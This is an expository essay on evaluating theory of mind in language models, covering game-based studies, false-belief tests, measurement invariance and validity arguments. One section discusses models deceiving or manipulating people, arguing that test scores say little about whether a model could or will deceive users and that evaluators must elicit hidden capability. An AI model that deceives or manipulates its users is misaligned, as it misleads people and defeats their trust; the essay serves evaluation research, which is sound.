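In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 model agents and 251 people play two games against opponents that respond to the player. Playing against an opponent with a fixed strategy, such as always choosing rock, requires very little insight. The agents were repeated runs of a few models, so they varied much less than 2,099 people would.

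In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking earns more points when the employer doesn't inspect, and working earns more when it does. The employer is a program that learns from the player's choices and predicts their reactions. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round and people averaged about 27.2, which is not a significant difference.

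With the ordinary prompt, the other three models earned significantly less than people. Telling them to predict the employer's choice before making their own raised all three scores, but only GPT-4.1 matched people, rising from 18.5 points to 27.8. DeepSeek rose from 18.0 to 25.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were significantly worse than chance. Gemini therefore can't have earned more by predicting the employer correctly, but it may have become less predictable itself. Across the eight groups of players, those that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more (correlation of .74).

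Points alone can't show how a player was thinking, so Sohail and colleagues also fitted models of choice, which are formulas that turn the history of a game into a probability for the next move. They compared three ways of learning:

- A reinforcement learner repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the opponent.
- A first-order player tracks how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
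- A second-order player also considers what the employer will conclude from the player's own behaviour.

The second-order player's belief that the employer won't inspect changes after each round like this:

new belief = old belief + η × (what the employer did − old belief) + κ × (what I did − what the employer expected of me)

Here not inspecting and working count as 1, and inspecting and shirking count as 0. The weights η and κ set how much the player learns from each surprise. Suppose I start with a belief of .50 that the employer won't inspect, with η at .3 and κ at .1. The employer doesn't inspect, which moves my belief up by .3 × .5, to .65. But I shirked, and I think the employer had put the chance of my working at 40 percent. That moves my belief down by .1 × .4, to .61, because the employer now has more reason to check on me. If κ is zero, the last term disappears and I am a first-order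 player.

The researchers fitted each formula's weights to a player's choices, then compared how well the formulas predicted choices they weren't fitted to. The second-order formula predicted best for both people and GPT-5. This is better evidence of recursive reasoning than a high score, because a player who wins by luck or by switching at random shouldn't produce that pattern.

The best-fitting formula of those tried can still describe a player poorly. Without the extra instruction, DeepSeek's choices fitted the reinforcement learner best, but when the researchers simulated new games with that formula, the player worked in 66 percent of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4 percent. Simulated play closely matched real play for people. For GPT-5, it reproduced how often the model worked and what it earned, but not how often it switched (43 percent of rounds in simulation, 53 percent in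 real play). GPT-5 therefore plays something like a second-order strategy, but the formula doesn't capture everything it does.

### GPT-5 at rock, paper, scissors

The second game tested whether players could adjust their depth of reasoning. A level-0 opponent follows its own habits. A level-1 opponent assumes you follow yours, so if you have been playing rock a lot, it plays paper. A level-2 opponent assumes you are trying to beat its habits, so if it has been playing scissors a lot, it expects you to play rock and plays paper. The best approach is to think exactly one level deeper than your opponent. People played 40 rounds against each of the three levels, and each model agent played 40 rounds against one of them. The models saw the letters J, Q and Z instead of the move names, because models tend to favour some of the usual names.

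GPT-5 earned more than people did against every opponent, by 1.58 standard deviations overall. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. A formula that estimates a player's beliefs about the opponent's level suggested that GPT-5 usually reasoned one step ahead of opponents at all three levels. People clearly did so only against the simplest opponent.

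Some of GPT-5's lead could come from having the last ten rounds in its prompt, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would make the comparison stronger. The estimates of depth are also uncertain. The analysis left out the 45 percent of rounds in which no belief about the opponent was dominant. Reasoning at the right depth was only weakly correlated with winning (.12 for GPT-5 and .16 for people, neither significant), although the correlations should be higher if the game rewards depth of reasoning.

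Games have a more basic validity problem because a player good at spotting patterns could win without attributing a mind to anyone. The opponents were programs that followed patterns and had no beliefs, although the researchers told the human participants that they were playing a real person. Riemer and colleagues' table-keeping program beat its simpler opponents by spotting patterns. Riemer and colleagues accept this because their definition of functional theory of mind requires only successful adaptation, not a model of another mind. Researchers who define theory of mind as attributing mental states need a further control. They could describe the same sequence of moves as coming from an opponent in one version and from a machine with a changing pattern in another. A player that does equally well in both is probably learning patterns, unless it also treats the machine as an opponent.

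Neither study reports how a model's play relates to its scores on tests such as the Strange Stories, so the games don't yet show whether those scores predict social behaviour.

### Scores as a warning of deception

People who assess the risks of AI models have reason to be interested in theory of mind, because deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, and the best-known tests are about false beliefs. But a score on these tests is weak evidence of whether a model could manipulate people. Inferring from a low score that a model is safe is more dangerous than inferring from a high score that it could manipulate people.

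A high score shows that a model can say what a character believes when the belief is false in the story. A deceiver has to choose a belief that would serve its purpose, work out how to produce it, and act without giving itself away. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* found a large drop in Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a similar task, in which it had to plan actions that would leave someone with a false belief. The evidence from children is thin. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list a few small studies in which scores didn't predict persuasion or deception, but the title of one describes how theory of mind "interconnects with persuasion skills", so that study presumably found a link in some of the children.

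A model that scores low on theory of mind tests could still mislead people, because persuasion doesn't always depend on insight into the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* distinguishes the two abilities, as its title indicates. A model can mislead many people with one confident, well-written falsehood, without modelling what any of them believed beforehand.

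A low score may also reflect the prompt. With one extra instruction, GPT-4.1 went from performing well below people in the inspection game to matching them, and a one-line reminder nearly closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap on predicting behaviour in SimpleToM. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would try such instructions, so an evaluator who wants to claim that a model can't do something has to try them first, along with worked examples and further training.

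Riemer and colleagues argue that functional measures are the ones that matter for judging how far a model could exploit people. They are right about capability, though a model could exploit a predictable opponent in a game and still be bad at deceiving a person, or the reverse. But no measure of capability shows whether a model will deceive anyone when it has the chance.

### When only behaviour will do

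Some uses of a model need nothing more than good predictions. If a manager asks why a colleague might be upset and then decides for herself what to do, the model doesn't have to act on its answer. Riemer and colleagues agree that literal theory of mind can be enough in such cases. Well-controlled story tests are then relevant evidence, though they still need checking against real situations. Other conclusions need evidence of a different kind:

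| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model takes account of what a user doesn't know | Ordinary tasks, such as writing instructions for a beginner, with no question about anyone's beliefs |
| The model adapts to different people | Repeated interaction with varied partners, compared with the best possible response to each |
| The model can persuade or deceive | Measured changes in what people believe or do, with serious attempts to get the best performance from the model |
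| The model won't deceive its users | Its conduct when deception would help it reach a goal |

A developer could also test directly whether story test scores predict social behaviour. It could score many versions of a model before release, then record how often users had to correct each version's wrong assumptions about what they knew or wanted. If the story scores predicted those corrections no better than a general reasoning test did, they would not help the developer decide which version to release.

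## Whether a test can be valid for people and not for machines

Kosinski drew a dilemma from language models' success on his false-belief tasks. In Ullman's paraphrase, we can trust the standard tests and concede that models that pass them have a theory of mind. Or we can deny that the models have one, but then we have to re-examine the tests and perhaps scrap them. Spelled out, the argument has an assumption that is easy to miss:

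1. Passing a false-belief test is good evidence that a person has a theory of mind.
2. Some language models pass false-belief tests.
3. If a result is good evidence of an ability in one test-taker, the same result is good evidence of it in any other.
4. So anyone who denies that these models probably have a theory of mind has to give up the tests for people too.

Kosinski at first accepted the tests as valid and credited the models with theory of mind. Ullman replied in 2023, mainly that the models didn't really pass, since GPT-3.5 failed his altered versions of the test items. That reply is much weaker now that some models answer every Sally-Anne question and most altered ones correctly. His second reply would still apply even if later models passed everything. It was that we could trust the tests for children and doubt them for machines, because the same result need not mean the same thing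 in both.

### A third option

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022; revised after Kosinski's study appeared) describes three positions on what a model's success means, without endorsing any of them.

The "duck test" position is that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. Researchers have used false-belief tests to argue that infants and apes can represent beliefs, so on this view, a machine's passing them should count as evidence too. If a model can learn to reason about beliefs from text alone, that would also show psychologists that such reasoning requires neither inborn knowledge nor social experience.

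"Axiomatic rejection" is the view that language models can't attribute beliefs whatever they score, for example because they have no body and no social life. A pass then shows only that the test is faulty. In 2009, a team used this kind of reasoning to expose a problem with common ways of analysing brain scans, when they reported apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. But everyone already agreed that the salmon was dead. People disagree about whether a language model can attribute beliefs, and on this view nothing a model did could settle the question.

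Kosinski uses a thought experiment to argue against ruling machines out in advance. He imagines starting with one artificial neuron, then adding and rearranging more until they form a perfect working copy of a person's brain. Nobody would credit the single neuron with a theory of mind, but he thinks we should credit the copy with one. The ability must appear somewhere along the way, so being made of artificial neurons can't rule it out. The argument is weaker against the objection that models lack a body or a social life, and it doesn't show how far along today's models are.

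The remaining position is differential validity, the view that the same test can support an inference about one population but not another. Trott and colleagues describe a version in which someone is sure that models can't represent beliefs but still trusts the tests for people. A more modest claim is easier to defend: passing is poor evidence that a model can represent beliefs, whether or not it can.

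Hu and colleagues illustrate this with their robot that passes the mirror test. In the test, an experimenter puts a red mark on the forehead of a child or an animal. If the child or animal reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection, that suggests it recognises itself. The robot's engineer programmed it to respond to red dots. The robot's passing doesn't show that it recognises itself or that the test was never valid for people, because people presumably don't work the way the robot does.

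Real programmers have done something similar. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes developers who themselves worked out the general solution to a type of intelligence test question and then wrote it into a program. One such program, ANALOGY, dates from the 1960s.

The robot shows that a test can be valid for people and not for a machine, but it doesn't show that this is true of language models. We know why the robot passes because someone programmed its only rule. GPT-4 wasn't programmed with a rule for the Sally-Anne test, so we can't explain its performance in the same way.

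The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often test-takers without the ability also pass. Suppose children who understand false beliefs pass a test 90 percent of the time, and children who don't understand them pass 10 percent of the time. If a child has a 50 percent chance of understanding false beliefs, a pass raises it to 90 percent. Now suppose models with the ability pass 95 percent of the time, but models without it pass 80 percent of the time because their training data contained so many similar stories. A pass then raises a 50 percent chance to only .95 / (.95 + .80), or 54 percent. A sceptic who can justify the 80 percent figure therefore has a good reason to treat the two passes differently.

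### The charge of special pleading

A sceptic who has trusted a test for forty years but rejects it when a machine passes seems to be making an arbitrary exception. The psychologists who said that autistic people "hacked out" the answers had no independent evidence for this, and a sceptic who makes the same claim about machines needs such evidence.

One kind concerns what the test-taker has had a chance to learn. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears 30 to 110 million words by age ten. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion, about 2,000 times the higher figure, and models' training text probably includes the tests. A model is therefore more likely than a child to have a way to pass without theory of mind, but this doesn't show that the model used one. Kosinski points out that children seem to learn about minds partly from stories, so exposure to stories doesn't by itself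 discredit a pass.

Errors are stronger evidence when they are the ones we would expect from a model that passes the test without reasoning about beliefs. GPT-4o's inferences about Jason's beliefs and desires didn't fit its own predictions of what he would do, and Olmo2 13B was often wrong about where the character who moved the object would look for it. A model that reasoned coherently about beliefs shouldn't make those mistakes. But they count only against those two models, and a sceptic can't assume that a newer one makes them too.

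Researchers can also study how a model produces its answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends disabling parts of open-weight models to see which ones contribute to a response. Trott and colleagues consider two possible results of such work. If models and people use different processes, we can keep the test for people and still deny that models reason about beliefs as people do. If the processes are similar, we would have to decide whether they deserve the name "belief attribution" in either models or people, so evidence about machines could weaken the case for the test in people.

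Machines also allow an experiment that would be impossible with children. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, but remove false-belief tests and any discussion of them from one copy's text. If that copy still passed the tests, familiarity with them couldn't be the explanation.

People who study animals have had this argument for decades. An ape that behaves differently when a rival can't see some food may be thinking about what the rival knows, or may only be reacting to the rival's posture. The philosopher Marta Halina proposes varying the cue, and Trott and colleagues recommend doing the same for language models. Closed eyes, a solid barrier and a turned head look different, but each stops someone from seeing. An animal that treats them all the same has probably grouped them by that shared effect. In a test for a model, a character could miss information because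 they are asleep in one story, behind a wall in another, and on a phone call with a bad connection in a third.

Trott and colleagues add that we should credit a model that passes a wide range of such experiments if we would credit people for the same results. A sceptic who accepts this in advance isn't engaged in special pleading, because a model could change her mind by passing them.

### Equal totals with different meanings

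Comparing a model's score with people's requires a further assumption, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has it if test-takers with the same level of an attribute have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition:

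F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the set of answers, ξ is the attribute, y is a particular level of that attribute, g is the group, and F gives the probability of each pattern of answers. The equation means that once we know someone's level of the attribute, also knowing their group does not help us predict their answers.

Equal totals don't show that a test is invariant. In this invented example, people and models have the same average:

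| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| What a sarcastic remark shows that the speaker knows | 95% | 55% |
| What a character learns by peeking through a window | 85% | 65% |
| Where a character will look after six people have moved the object | 65% | 85% |
| What Ana thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev believes | 55% | 95% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

People seem to lose marks here when there is a lot to remember, while models seem to lose them when they have to work out what someone has noticed. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that people and models were equally good at theory of mind. If the questions worked the same way in both groups, the ones that people found easy would generally be easy for models too.

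Researchers usually test for invariance by fitting a formula to the answers in each group. In a simple version, the score on a question is α + λξ plus random error, where ξ is the amount of the attribute, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and λ is how much each extra unit of ξ adds. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists three steps. Across the groups, the questions should fall under the same factors (configural invariance), each question should have the same λ (metric invariance), and each should have the same α (scalar invariance).

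Suppose ability ξ runs from 0 to 10, and the expected score on a question is 20 + 7ξ for people but 80 + ξ for models. A score of 85 then corresponds to an ability of about 9.3 in a person but only 5 in a model. A model with no ability would still have an expected score of 80.

Personality and attitude questionnaires provide real examples. Some of their items are reversed, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. In people, average answers to ordinary and reversed items correlated at −.69 to −.82. In models, the correlation was positive, at .61 to .81, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with its opposite. This response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models' answers and 9 to 16 percent in people's.

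An average score can hide such a bias. If a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item, and half the items are reverse-scored, its average is 3, the midpoint of the scale. According to Sühr and colleagues, people's averages on one personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's average would fall within the human range.

False-belief questions have right answers, so a tendency to agree wouldn't affect them in the same way. Other answering habits can still distort a total score, as probably happened with LLaMA2-70B on the faux pas test. Apparently no one has published an invariance analysis of theory of mind tests given to both people and models. The closest work is by Trott and colleagues, who compared how people and 41 models answered 192 versions of false-belief stories. The model that matched people best accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in people's answers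 across versions.

An invariance analysis would also need a sample of models, and it isn't clear what would count as one. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many adapted from the same few. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether one model should count as an individual or as a whole population.

Strict invariance may be too demanding a requirement. *GYROval* reports that researchers dispute it, and that questionnaires often fail it when used to compare people from different cultures. Demanding it only of machines would be another kind of special pleading. How much invariance we need also depends on the claim. We need to know that a score means the same thing for both before we say that GPT-4 performs like a six-year-old, but we only need evidence about GPT-4 to say that it is good at predicting where characters will look.

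### Moving a weak test to machines

Differential validity would justify continuing to use these tests on people, but some of them aren't good tests for people either. Bloom and German argued against the false-belief task in 2000, long before any language model could pass it, so their criticism wasn't a reaction to machines passing. The second half of Kosinski's dilemma is close to the truth for the Eyes Test. There are good reasons to doubt that it measures theory of mind in people, and none of them depends on how GPT-4o scored.

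Wang and colleagues argue that the weaknesses of human tests persist in models and get worse. That is right about some weaknesses, but others shrink:

| Weakness in people | What happens when a model takes the test |
|---|---|
| People fail because of memory or vocabulary | Usually shrinks, since the model has the whole text and knows the words |
| A familiar plot gives away the answer | Gets worse, since the model has probably read many such stories |
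| Scores are unreliable because the test is short | Can shrink, since a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring |
| The answer key rests on majority opinion | Stays, and may favour a model that has learned what most people say |
| The test-taker only watches other people | Stays, unless researchers redesign the task |

Treating the test-taker as an observer is a common weakness of theory of mind tests. Wang and colleagues cite a review that found it in 17 of 23 classic measures. In a survey of 21 papers on models, 12 treated the model as an observer and only three made it an active participant.

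Failing a test could therefore be more informative about a model than about a three-year-old, because the failure is harder to blame on memory. Passing is less informative, because the model, unlike the child, may have been trained on the literature about the test.

If a test hasn't been shown to be valid for people, giving it to a model can't supply the missing evidence. For example, if we don't know whether the Strange Stories measure theory of mind or vocabulary in adults, we can't find out from a model's excellent score. Models may still help to find flaws in the tests. Trott and colleagues suggest giving models a range of theory of mind tests to see how much of people's performance the statistics of language could explain. If simple patterns in text were enough to pass a test, its designers would have reason to revise it, though a pattern that takes 200 billion words to learn may not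 be available to a child.

### What each account of validity would demand

Freiesleben's main argument for using Cronbach and Meehl's network account with language models is that the other two accounts of validity are hard to apply.

Borsboom's causal account would require finding a theory of mind at work inside a model, but research on models' inner mechanisms has mainly explained narrow things, such as how they represent the Golden Gate Bridge or do addition. A defender of the account could reply that a model's ability is just its behaviour. Freiesleben answers that one kind of behaviour generally doesn't cause another, so the account would then be a study of correlations, much like the network account. The defender could instead conclude that no test of a model's abilities is valid, but Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict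 what models do even if nothing inside the model corresponds to them.

Messick and Kane's account avoids the question of what exists inside the model. Freiesleben thinks the account will become more useful later, when the meaning of terms like "theory of mind" is clearer and the legal and ethical uses of scores matter more.

On the network account, researchers might predict, before they build any tests, that success in reasoning about false beliefs correlates more strongly with success on faux pas stories than with success in arithmetic. Such predictions are much easier to check with models than with people, because people rarely have the patience to take fifty tests.

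Freiesleben would start from theories of human abilities, because readers will take a word like "reasoning" to mean what it means for people. For reasoning, his example, psychologists have a well-supported theory of related abilities. They have nothing comparable for theory of mind, since tests for adults barely correlate with one another, so a network of related abilities for it would begin with disputes that psychologists haven't settled.

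Researchers also have no simple way to tell whether a prediction failed because of the test or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is a sensible starting point, but someone who always blamed the test could protect any theory indefinitely, which is what LaCroix accuses autism researchers of doing.

### Tests made for machines

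Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They argue that designers calibrate a psychological test for a particular population. They want researchers to find out how models differ from one another, and then build and validate tests of those differences.

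*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) examined what distinguishes models' answers to human questionnaires, and found a dimension linked to how far a model attributes experiences to itself. No one would have looked for this dimension in people, who take for granted that they have experiences.

Tests designed for people can also mislead when given to language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable, but they didn't match what the models did in realistic tasks, and sometimes suggested the opposite. Designing a test for models doesn't automatically solve this problem. Judging by its title, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch with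 a test designed for them.

The human tests for theory of mind are easier to drop than the human concept. Researchers could define a new ability, such as keeping track of which character has which information, and measure it well, but they would need a further argument to call it theory of mind. Sühr and colleagues accept that a claim about a machine trait with a clear human counterpart needs strong links to signs of the human trait, which puts them closer to Freiesleben than their title suggests. Muchovej and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the concept of a theory of mind but allowing a model's theory to differ from ours.

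A test for machines can also be too narrow if it accepts only humanlike solutions. Kosinski points out that insects, birds and mammals developed wings independently. A test of flight that required feathers would wrongly exclude bats. The philosopher Ned Block, whom Trott and colleagues cite, gave much the same warning about chauvinism as Millière and Rathkopf. He also warned of the opposite mistake of defining a mental ability so loosely that something like the robot at the mirror would have it.

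A sceptic therefore has to show that a model's method fails where an understanding of beliefs wouldn't, not just that it differs from ours. The robot's rule would fail if somebody put the red dot on the wall.

### What "95 percent on a false-belief battery" would support

Suppose a company's new model answers 190 of 200 false-belief questions correctly, and the company wants to let it tutor children in arithmetic without a teacher checking its work. A good tutor notices when a pupil has a false belief, such as that 0.15 is larger than 0.9 because 15 is larger than 9. Kane's approach divides the argument from the score to the decision into four steps.

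To turn a model's answers into a score, the company needs evidence that the answer key is right and that no simple habit would produce a high score. If the key is wrong on ten of the 200 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95 percent. If 180 of the questions are about a mistaken character and only 20 are true-belief controls, a model that always answers as if the character is mistaken would score 90 percent. The company should have people answer the questions too, check any question where their answers differ from the key, and report scores on the false-belief and true-belief questions separately.

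If the 200 questions are independent of one another, the model's accuracy on similar questions is probably between 91 and 97 percent. But if they are really 20 plots in ten versions each, and the model got every version of one plot wrong, then it has passed 19 of 20 plots and the range is about 76 to 99 percent. The company needs new plots that the model can't have trained on. It also needs more than one type of task, since GPT-4 solved 90 percent of Kosinski's Smarties-type tasks but only 60 percent of his Sally-Anne-type ones.

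**From similar questions to the ability.** Differential validity matters most at this step, because a model has more ways than a child to get the answers without thinking about beliefs. The company should vary how characters come to know things, as Halina suggests, and compare the model's results with people's. It should also ask equally difficult questions about plain facts, and check that the model's predictions of characters' actions fit the beliefs it attributes to them. Good results would support the claim that the model attributes beliefs well in short stories, but not that it understands feelings or notices a faux pas. To claim that it attributes beliefs as well as an adult does, the company would also need evidence that the questions work the same way for the model and for adults.

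A tutoring model has to infer, without being told, that a pupil has a false belief from a few wrong answers, and then correct it. The company could test this with pupils whose misunderstandings teachers have already identified. If the model found and corrected the misunderstandings of 70 percent of these pupils, it would fail 300 out of 1,000, whereas someone who relied on the battery score alone might have expected it to fail 50. Whether 300 is acceptable depends on how many a teacher would fail and how much harm an uncorrected misunderstanding does.

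If the company runs that trial, it can decide whether to use the model for arithmetic tutoring without settling whether the model has a theory of mind. It would need to show that the model has one only to justify relying on it in situations the trial didn't cover, such as comforting a pupil who has just failed an exam.
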